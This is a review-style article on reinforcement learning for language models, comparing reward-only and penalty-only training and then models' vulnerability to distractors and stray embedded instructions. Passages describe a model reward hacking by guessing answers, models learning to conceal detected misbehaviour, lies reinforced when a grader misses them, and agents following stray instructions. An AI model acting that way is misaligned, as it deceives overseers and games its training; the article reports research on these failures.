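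A network stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and calculates the token's logit by multiplying this vector with one that represents the context. Suppose that the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). A step of that size changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. The logit of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the developer intended, but the logit of "Yes" has risen relative to both. The update mostly reflects how "No" and "Never" differ, because what they have in common largely cancels out.

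The same thing can happen with whole answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a loss term for imitating the preferred answers. Penalising a bad refusal can evidently weaken refusal in general if the network represents good and bad refusals in nearly the same way.

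### Penalties on old answers

Generating and scoring answers is expensive, so developers often reuse them. Penalties are much more dangerous in off-policy training, where a model learns from answers written by another model or an earlier version of itself, than in on-policy training, where it learns from its own current answers.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why. A reward in the logarithmic form has a limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, but a penalty can keep improving the objective without limit as the probability approaches 0. The logarithm is about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and about −13.8 at one in a million. On-policy training mostly avoids the problem because the model rarely produces a very unlikely answer again to be penalised, whereas a stored answer can be penalised each time the developer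 reuses it, however unlikely it has become.

*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeatedly penalising a stored output makes it less likely, but each push away from it is no weaker than the last. The push from a repeated reward weakens as the output becomes more likely. In a language model, the push on a penalised token's own logit can't exceed 1, but it stays close to 1 long after the model has stopped producing the token. In a robot controller that picks a speed or an angle from a bell curve, the push grows as the centre of the curve gets further from the penalised action, so the centre moves away faster and faster.

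Training can settle if the rewards are strong enough relative to the penalties. Huo and colleagues use ρ for the total weight of the penalties divided by that of the rewards. Training settles at the average rewarded action plus ρ/(1 − ρ) times the difference between the average rewarded and penalised actions. For example, a robot might be learning to throw from data in which rewarded throws average 10 metres per second and penalised ones average 8. If the penalties weigh half as much as the rewards, the robot settles at 12 metres per second. If they weigh nine-tenths as much, it settles at 28, and if they weigh the same, it never settles. Overshooting a little can help because the best throw may be faster than any in the data, and Huo and colleagues report that a moderate overshoot sometimes improved performance. Their proof assumes that the algorithm reuses a fixed set of data indefinitely,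 and fresh data would change the result.

In GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the rewards and penalties have equal total weight. This balance is safe when the model trains on fresh answers, but with a fixed set of old answers it puts training at the point where Huo and colleagues' stable solution disappears.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) finds the same boundary with a different method. Its algorithm subtracts an adjustable number, the baseline, from every score. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a baseline of 0 ignores the wrong answers and a baseline of 1 ignores the right ones. The choice of baseline does not affect the average update on-policy, but off-policy it changes the final result of training. Arnal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training with a baseline below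 the data's average score leads to varied answers that score at least as well on average as the data. Once the baseline reaches that average, the model typically ends up giving a single answer, which need not be the best one.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with high-school mathematics problems. They scored each answer +1 or −1 and replaced the model generating the answers only once every 250 steps. Accuracy improved as the baseline rose towards the average score from below. When the baseline equalled each group's average, all seven training runs eventually collapsed. Seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable, and a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

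Such a small change can help because lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score of every stored answer, right or wrong. The extra term acts as weak SFT on the old data, which keeps the model close to that data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a related algorithm. A lower baseline makes training more stable, but a very low one makes learning slow.

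Another remedy is to reduce the penalty on an answer as the answer becomes less likely. Le Roux and colleagues multiply the penalty by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. If the answer is now a tenth as likely as it was, it gets a tenth of the penalty. Rewards keep their full weight. In tests with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but performance then collapsed, until most of the output no longer contained an answer in the required form. With the reduced penalties, the model kept improving and did better than when trained on right answers alone.

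Tapering changes which balance of reward and penalty works best. Arnal and colleagues recommend emphasising rewards when the data are old, but Le Roux and colleagues got their best results when right answers carried only 10–20% of the total weight. If half the answers are right and the scores are +1 and −1, a baseline of 0.6 gives right answers a weight of 0.4 and wrong ones 1.6, so right answers carry 20% of the total. That baseline is far above the average score of 0, where Arnal and colleagues' theory predicts collapse. The two results are compatible because tapering greatly reduces the penalties on answers that the model has already become unlikely to give. Penalties from old data still contain useful information if the algorithm stops applying them in time.

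GRPO and PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, have a cruder safeguard called clipping. At Zhu and colleagues' setting, a penalty stops acting on a token once the token's probability has fallen by 20%, until the model generates new answers. Le Roux and colleagues found that clipping made PPO stable but left it unable to learn much from old data. Even with clipping and fresh answers, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone. Performance did not decline when they added rewards at a tenth of the usual weight.

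### Predicting harm separately

All these methods combine good and bad outcomes into one number, which loses information. A total of −4 could come from a slightly unpleasant outcome, or from a benefit of 6 and an injury of 10.

*Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* introduces MaxPain, an algorithm that learns from reward and punishment separately. Q-learning, a standard RL method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best possible choices afterwards. MaxPain predicts reward this way, but predicts harm by assuming the worst possible choices. The agent then scales the two predictions and combines them to choose an action.

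Suppose a robot can reach its charger along a ledge, for a reward of 10, or by a detour, for a reward of 9. Falling from the ledge brings a penalty of 10. Q-learning values the ledge at 10, because a robot that always makes the best choices never falls, and therefore favours the ledge. But a robot that is still learning makes mistakes. If it predicts reward and harm separately, weights them equally and subtracts the harm, the ledge is worth 5 − 5 = 0 and the detour 4.5. The robot would choose the ledge only if it gave reward more than about 91% of the weight.

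In simulations of a grid world and a car that must get up a hill, MaxPain improved early learning and made exploration much safer. The advantage should be greatest while the agent is still making mistakes, since best-case predictions become more realistic as the agent improves.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm also supports keeping the harm signal separate from the reward. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter trained the arm to reach for targets without pushing its two joints to their limits. In one version, they subtracted a penalty from the reward when a joint came near its limit. In another, they left the reward unchanged and gave the network an extra input that signalled the danger, much like pain. Penalties slowed learning, whether they rose suddenly or gradually. In the group's earlier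 work, the extra input had made the arm more precise without slowing it down.

This result may depend on the algorithm, which changes the arm's behaviour only after an outcome better than it predicted. Its designers reasoned that moving away from a bad action does not necessarily lead to a better one. Penalties could therefore affect the arm's behaviour only indirectly, by changing the algorithm's predictions. Neither study involved a language model.

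### Penalties that depend on detection

Every calculation so far has assumed that the score is correct. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* questions that assumption. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though only the first sounds sensible, because the penalty can only follow a lie that someone or something detects. He is writing about future RL agents rather than current language models, but the argument applies to any system that learns from scores.

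Suppose a lie earns 0.2 more reward than an honest answer, perhaps because people like hearing it, but receives a penalty of 1 if the grader detects it. If the grader catches half of all lies, a lie earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average relative to an honest answer, so honesty is the better policy. If the grader catches a subtler lie only 10% of the time, that lie earns 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, so lying is better. A larger penalty would help, but only until the model found a lie that was even harder to catch.

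Normalisation makes this worse. Suppose a grader gives −1 for each lie it detects and 0 for everything else. If a group contains an honest answer, an undetected lie and two detected lies, normalisation turns their scores of 0, 0, −1 and −1 into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces the undetected lie as much as the honest answer, although the developer intended only to punish lying. Experiments have found that models penalised for detected misbehaviour can learn to conceal it.

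## Training runs that separate reward from penalty

The calculations suggest that rewarding right answers makes a model's output less varied, while penalising wrong answers keeps it varied. Researchers can check this by training two copies of the same model on the same problems, one using only right answers and the other using only wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2025, and other researchers have tried related experiments with different models and tasks.

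### One model, two training signals

Zhu and colleagues' main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on a lot of mathematics. They trained it on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model generated eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One run updated the model only from right answers (reward only) and another only from wrong answers (penalty only). For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

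The single-signal runs trained on fewer answers per batch than PPO and GRPO, and lacked their small extra penalty for drifting away from the original model. The reward-only and penalty-only runs are easier to compare with each other, although the penalty-only run had less to learn from as the model made fewer mistakes.

The researchers then drew 256 answers to each test problem and calculated Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If c of the n answers to a problem are right, the chance that k answers picked at random include a right one is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if two of four answers are right, only one of the six possible pairs contains no right answer, so Pass@2 is 5/6. The results on the MATH test problems, in per cent, were:

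| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Reward only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalty only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| Penalty plus a tenth of the reward | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

Training with penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. Rewards alone also raised single-attempt accuracy, but the untrained model did better once each model had four attempts. After 256 attempts, the reward-only model had still not solved 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. Rewarding right answers had made some solutions so unlikely that the model no longer found them.

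Zhu and colleagues tracked this loss of variety by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy fell quickly when training used only rewards and stayed close to its original level when training used only penalties, with PPO and GRPO in between. Rewarding one wording takes probability from the others. The model also keeps being rewarded on problems it always solves, which concentrates its answers further, while penalties stop once it no longer gets a problem wrong.

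The last row of the table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, a compromise from Zhu and colleagues that keeps penalties at full strength and multiplies rewards by 0.1. It matched PPO when the model had a single attempt, and it kept nearly all of the original variety.

### Small tests and strong models

The researchers also used two smaller tests, AIME 2025 and AMC23, which come from American mathematics competitions. On a single attempt, the reward-only model scored higher than the penalty-only model on both, with 11.6% against 10.0% on AIME and 62.6% against 60.9% on AMC23. Across all the tests, neither signal was consistently better for single-attempt accuracy.

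With 256 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, the penalty-only model solved 16 (53.3%), the untrained model solved 14 (46.7%), and Weighted-REINFORCE solved 17. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, so a varied model could gain a problem or two by luck. The MATH result is more trustworthy because that test is far larger.

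Both models in the study also started with strong mathematical skills. The second, Qwen3-4B, has one mode in which it reasons at length before answering and another in which it does not. In the long-reasoning mode, it already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on one attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the other mode to see which signals would bring out an ability it was known to have. Training with penalties alone reached 94.0% and GRPO reached 93.9%, but training with rewards alone brought no improvement and made Pass@k considerably worse on MATH and AMC23. This is an impressive result for penalties, but it doesn't show that they can teach a skill that earlier training hadn't already produced.

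### Training on right answers alone

Other work gives a more favourable picture of rewards. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested a method called RAFT, in which a model writes several answers to each problem, discards the wrong ones and learns to imitate the rest. It then repeats the process with new answers. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for answers that have become slightly out of date. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, which matters because Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models. Average single-attempt accuracy on three mathematics tests, in per cent, was:

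| Training | Signals | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Reward | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Reward | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without using any wrong answers. It learned faster at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds, when its entropy had fallen, and GRPO overtook it. On Llama, the researchers then let a token's probability grow by up to 28%, rather than 20%, before the model generated new answers. This steadied the entropy and improved later training. Some of the damage from reward-only training therefore depends on how the algorithm applies the rewards.

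Xiong and colleagues identified which penalties were harmful, though they did not train a model on penalties alone. When they trained Llama with REINFORCE, using scores of +1 and −1, the biggest improvement came from dropping every problem on which all the sampled answers were wrong. Dropping those with only right answers made little difference. GRPO ignores both kinds of problem automatically, and Xiong and colleagues credit this for most of its advantage over REINFORCE.

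The finding is evidence against the idea, suggested by the dogs that chased lures, that penalties might be most useful when the learner almost never succeeds. If a model has no good answer to a problem, making one wrong answer less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only run also included problems like this, but probably not many, since before training their model would have got all eight answers wrong on only about 12% of the MATH test problems.

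### When one signal is not enough

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B again; Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained; and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model. For the runs that used both signals, they trained with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO.

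| Model | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess without showing any reasoning | Made no steady progress and began to produce garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

Qwen3-8B-Base failed when trained with either signal alone. With reward only, its answers became shorter until it gave just a final answer. The scoring rewarded a lucky guess as much as a careful solution, and the model exploited this flaw to score well, which is a form of reward hacking. With penalty only, each update moved probability away from likely tokens, and some of it eventually went to nonsense. Tang and colleagues conclude that training needs both signals, and that Zhu and colleagues' result for penalties alone holds only for certain models.

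The choice of model may not fully explain the difference. Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues made four, so more of the penalties fell on answers produced by an earlier version of the model. The theoretical work found that such penalties can make training unstable. Tang and colleagues also trained for 300 steps, and Zhu and colleagues themselves saw penalty-only training deteriorate after hundreds of steps. Both studies are consistent with the idea that penalties alone work for a limited time on a model that is already good at the task.

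Tang and colleagues show these runs as training curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They report that penalty-only training scored lower than reward-only training on the training problems but higher on held-out problems, and infer that penalties help a model generalise. But in the DeepSeek model, their example, both kinds of training made the model worse, and penalty-only training just did less damage.

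Another of their measures counts the short sequences of words in a model's answers that have not appeared earlier in training. Training with only penalties produced the most new sequences, and training with only rewards produced the fewest. The researchers interpret a high count as the discovery of new lines of reasoning, but garbled text would also score highly.

The researchers varied the weights on reward and penalty for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between them mattered more than the size of either. The best ratio was 0.5, which gives rewards half their usual weight relative to penalties. They also tested Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE on all three models. It beat DAPO by about one percentage point on each model, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and programming. This is only weak evidence for favouring penalties, because the reported uncertainty was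 often nearly as large as the gain. The researchers used the same five tests to choose the best version of each model, which tends to inflate the scores.

Adjusting the weight of particular tokens had a larger effect. The researchers initially doubled the weight of the least likely fifth of tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong ones, then phased out the extra weight over 200 steps. This beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. According to the token calculations, rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a very likely one tends to even out the probabilities, which helps to explain the gain. The choice of tokens may matter more than the overall balance of reward and penalty.

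### When the checker misses mistakes

In many tasks, a penalty is more reliable than a reward. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may have a bug that the tests missed. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs written by Qwen3-4B that had passed the public tests. They found that 21% were wrong on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO, all collections of programming problems. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many faulty ones.

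Their method penalises the programs that fail and does not reward the ones that pass. Two safeguards limit the penalties. The penalty on an answer fades as the answer becomes less likely than it was in a reference model. The algorithm also multiplies each penalty by the share of the 16 answers to the same problem that passed, so the penalties have a quarter of their strength if four passed and no effect if none did. Training without the second safeguard gave worse results, which supports Xiong and colleagues' finding about problems that a model never solves.

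The resulting trade-off was much sharper than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | CodeContests, Pass@1 | CodeContests, Pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| Penalty only, with safeguards | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

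With 512 attempts per problem, the penalty-only model solved many problems that neither the untrained model nor the GRPO model could. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that it had become more capable. With a single attempt, the GRPO model did better, even though some of its rewards had gone to faulty code. Penalty-only training raised the single-attempt score by less than two points on CodeContests and slightly lowered it on LiveCodeBench.

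The large gain at Pass@512 is also hard to use in practice. Pass@512 counts a problem as solved if any of the 512 programs is correct, but the user still has to find that program. The method is meant for people who have only an incomplete checker, which cannot reliably distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones that also pass.

Penalties also depend on the checker finding enough mistakes. In a test with olympiad problems, the models checked their own answers and caught only about 9–13% of the wrong ones. In this test, GRPO scored slightly higher than the penalty-only method at Pass@16 on the larger of the two models, Qwen3-8B (77.0% versus 76.5%).

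After training models on CodeContests, Xu and colleagues also tested them on three other programming collections. The penalty-only model averaged 29.5% at Pass@16, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model and 23.3% for GRPO. This is encouraging, although the new problems were still programming problems. The models also had 16 attempts at each problem, which favours a more varied model, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to a single answer.

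### Keeping variety while using rewards

Rewards reduce variety partly because the algorithm sees only a few answers to each problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often it will miss an unusual but correct method. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability s, and uses the unusual method with probability r. The probability that GRPO learns from a group of N answers without seeing the unusual method is:

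(1 − r)ᴺ − (s − r)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no answer uses the unusual method. The formula then subtracts the cases in which the answers are all right or all wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from them. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.05, the result is 45% for two answers, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. In this example, groups of eight, which are common in practice, are worse for variety than much smaller or much larger groups.

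Generating 32 answers to every problem takes a lot of compute, so Plyusov and colleagues instead weaken the updates on problems that the model usually solves. The simplest version multiplies each update by the share of wrong answers. If six of eight answers are right, the update has a quarter of its normal strength. With eight answers per problem, a version of this method raised GRPO's average Pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. They report that accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

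This weighting is almost the reverse of the one used by Xu and colleagues, who weaken penalties on problems that the model rarely solves. The two are compatible because they prevent different kinds of damage. Penalties do the most harm when the model has no good alternative, while rewards reduce the variety of its answers most when it already succeeds.

### Right once or right every time

Pass@256 measures whether a model finds at least one right answer in 256 attempts, but a reliable model has to give right answers repeatedly. Suppose Model A has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while Model B always solves 90% of problems and never solves the rest. Both score 90% on a single attempt. With eight attempts, Model A will almost certainly solve every problem at least once, while Model B stays at 90%. But Model A gets all eight attempts right on only 43% of problems, compared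 with 90% for Model B.

While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zhu and colleagues tracked the share of training problems on which all eight answers were right, and it was highest under reward only. Their test results also reveal how often two answers to the same problem were both right. Doubling Pass@1 counts those cases twice, and Pass@2 counts them once, so the difference between the two is the share of cases in which both answers were right. For reward only on MATH, this is 2 × 74.1 − 78.3 = 69.9%. The same calculation for the other runs gives these percentages:

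| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 2.5 | 25.8 |
| Reward only | 69.9 | 9.1 | 55.3 |
| Penalty only | 69.0 | 5.4 | 51.8 |
| PPO | 70.6 | 3.8 | 54.0 |
| GRPO | 70.9 | 5.9 | 54.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 70.4 | 5.9 | 54.0 |

By this measure, training with only rewards beat training with only penalties on all three tests, including MATH, where the rewards-only model was less accurate on a single attempt. The margin on MATH is less than a point and the other two tests are small, so this is only weak evidence that rewards make right answers more repeatable. Still, it shows that the variety that helps a model succeed once in 256 attempts can make it less consistent. Penalties look better when a program can check many attempts and keep a right one. For a person who will act on the first answer, the evidence favours using both signals.

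Even this calculation covers only repeated attempts at an unchanged problem. None of these experiments added distractors to the problems, so they do not show whether either signal makes a model easier to distract.

Most of the tests measured success at mathematics, programming, science or logic, not honesty or other conduct. Plyusov and colleagues also used IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, but their experiments did not separate reward from penalty. Tang and colleagues wanted to study agents that search the web or write code over many steps, but lacked the computing budget. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that researchers still judge the training of such agents largely by whether the whole task succeeded. By that measure, an agent could get full marks even if it deleted someone's files while completing its task.

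## Tests under distraction

The training runs in the previous section used problems without distractors. Other experiments add distractors and measure how far performance falls.

The Distracting Control Suite (2021) tested agents that learn from pixels by changing the background, colours and camera angle in simulated control tasks. Agents trained on the plain versions failed. As in CoinRun, their rewards had not depended on telling the task apart from its surroundings.

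Other researchers used text as the distraction. Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and language models solved noticeably fewer of them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, point out that those tests used one distractor at a time and problems with short solutions. Later studies add much more irrelevant text to a wider range of tasks, and several also train models to resist the distraction.

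### Random text and lookalike text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from 11 existing datasets. These include questions about documents, difficult reasoning problems, alignment tests, such as those for social bias, and customer-service tasks that require tools. Each of the 2,766 examples has a clean version and three versions with different distractors: a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question. The researchers filtered out any distractor that could help with the answer.

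They tested seven models, all of which reason at length before answering. The average scores were:

| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Lookalike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
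| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lookalike text lowered every model's score the most. A high clean score did not guarantee robustness. With lookalike text, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 62% of its clean score and gpt-oss-120b kept 70%.

These averages exaggerate some of the falls because they are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply. The last model in the table loses 81% of its performance by this measure, largely because it scored 0.8 on one customer-service test. With ordinary averages, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's falls from 80.2 to 57.0.

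The damage also varied greatly between tasks. Lookalike text cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require facts from several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on customer service in a shop. On the AIME mathematics problems, the score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model doesn't have to decide which sources to rely on, as it does when working from documents.

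On a test of social bias, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. Lee and colleagues attribute these falls to random text and conclude that even random content can make a model misaligned, but their results table lists both falls under lookalike text. Random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score only to 90.0, and random chats to 84.0. Another alignment test, about survival instinct, gives their broader claim some support, because a random chat cut the same model's score from 84.4 to 53.7. But a confused model also picks wrong answers, so a lower score on a test like this does not necessarily mean that the model's values have changed.

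When Lee and colleagues gave models a retriever, a calculator and the ability to work in several steps, the models did better on tasks without distractors but worse on tasks with them. They suggest that an agent treats whatever its tools return as reliable, and so uses a mistake from one step as evidence in the next.

### Stray instructions and larger models

Some distractors look like instructions. A user might ask a model to translate a document that contains an editor's note such as "revise this paragraph", or the words "Output as JSON" left over from another program. The model should translate these words along with the rest, but it may follow them instead.

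Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested this with the DistractionIF benchmark. Each example has one real instruction and a text that contains three stray ones, drawn from a list of more than 40. A model passes only if it does the task, ignores all three stray instructions and gets the format right. This standard is strict, since a model that met each of the five criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of the examples.

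In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model did best. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models over-interpret the text, looking for structure and meaning where a small model treats it as one block, and so take a stray note as something the user wants done.

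The rule does not hold for every model. The strongest commercial models generally did better than the others, although none was fully robust. Turning on reasoning improved the results of all three Qwen3 models with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. It worsened the results of the other Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters. Because the largest model has the mixture-of-experts design, Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the design from that of size.

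NoisyBench gives another reason to doubt that more reasoning always helps. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used for reasoning and the less accurate they became. Distractor length does not explain this, because longer distractors did not produce longer answers. Lee and colleagues infer that the models used the extra tokens to examine irrelevant material. The extra reasoning may not have caused the mistakes, since a confusing question could independently lead to both.

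Su and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' probabilities, using a measure called perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. An average of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means that the text is more likely under the model. They divided the perplexity of bad answers, which followed the stray instructions, by that of good answers. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for a model with 32 billion parameters, so the larger model rated the bad answers much closer in likelihood to the good ones.

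The bad answers all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Larger models in the same family may assign those answers a higher probability simply because they write in a similar way. Comparing the models on bad answers from an unrelated model would help to test this explanation.

### How irrelevant words reach the answer

A single word in the prompt can distract a model. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models an unfinished sentence, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with other text in front of it. Any word in that text became more likely as the next word, even if the researchers had picked it at random. They call this contextual entrainment. The word's probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the model would often still give the right answer.

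False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, and related statements sometimes helped. One model, asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", favoured "love" and "football". It favoured "Spanish" when the prompt first stated that the main language of Russia is Russian. A model that ignored everything except the question would lose this help.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured the effect on the right answer itself. With the sentence "The capital of Germany is", different additions changed the logit of "Berlin" by these amounts:

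| Text placed before the sentence | Change in logit | Effect on the weight of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | About 120 times as large |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | About 6 times as large |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | About 0.8 times as large |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | About a third |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | About a tenth |
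| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | About a fourteenth |

The last column is e raised to the power of the change in the logit of "Berlin", which is the factor by which its softmax numerator changes. If a remark about computers only made "computers" more likely, it would not lower the logit of "Berlin", so copying cannot be the whole explanation.

Both groups of researchers traced distraction to attention heads. Each head is a small part of the network that assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes information from the heavily weighted ones to the position where the model predicts the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Niu and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads.

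Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each head to find the smallest set responsible for entrainment. For questions about capital cities, the set contained 36 heads. Without any added text, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among the model's possible next words. The added text moved it up to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back down to about 1,290th. Switching them off had little effect on other abilities, such as translation and correcting spelling. But the set differed between kinds of question, so switching off the capital-city heads would not necessarily reduce the distraction in questions about currencies.

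Kukreja and colleagues looked for a slightly different kind of head. They scored each head by multiplying the share of its attention that went to the irrelevant text by the fall in its direct support for the right answer. If a head gave 40% of its attention to the remark about computers and its support for "Berlin" fell by 0.5, it would score 0.2. The high-scoring heads, which they call intrusion heads, shifted attention from the question to the irrelevant text. The right answer lost support mainly because these heads contributed less from the question, while the irrelevant text did little to lower its support directly.

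They report that stopping about ten of these heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks. They also report that blocking the same heads helped across tasks and types of distractor. This differs from Niu and colleagues' finding, but the two searches used different criteria and may have found different parts of the same process.

Distraction is hard to remove without side effects. In a cruder intervention, Kukreja and colleagues restored the output of all the heads in the middle of the network to what it would have been without the added text. This reversed 41–90% of the damage to the right answer's logit, but it also removed 45–87% of the benefit from text that contained the answer.

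The five models in Kukreja and colleagues' study had only been pretrained, so distraction does not require reward training. Niu and colleagues found entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too, which shows that ordinary post-training does not remove it. Training against distractors therefore has to counter an often useful tendency that the model already has.

### Rewarding the answer or the use of evidence

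Lee and colleagues compared several ways to make models more robust. They built a training set that mixes questions with distractors and with hints that contain useful information, then used it for both SFT and RL. The RL runs used GRPO, with another language model judging whether the final answer was right. The average scores with lookalike text were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
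|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Better prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| SFT | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| RL on final answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| RL on final answers and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

SFT made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. They argue that RL avoids this.

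The last row adds what Lee and colleagues call a rationale-aware reward. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning. A judge compares this section with a reference, and the model earns the extra reward if it has found the right material.

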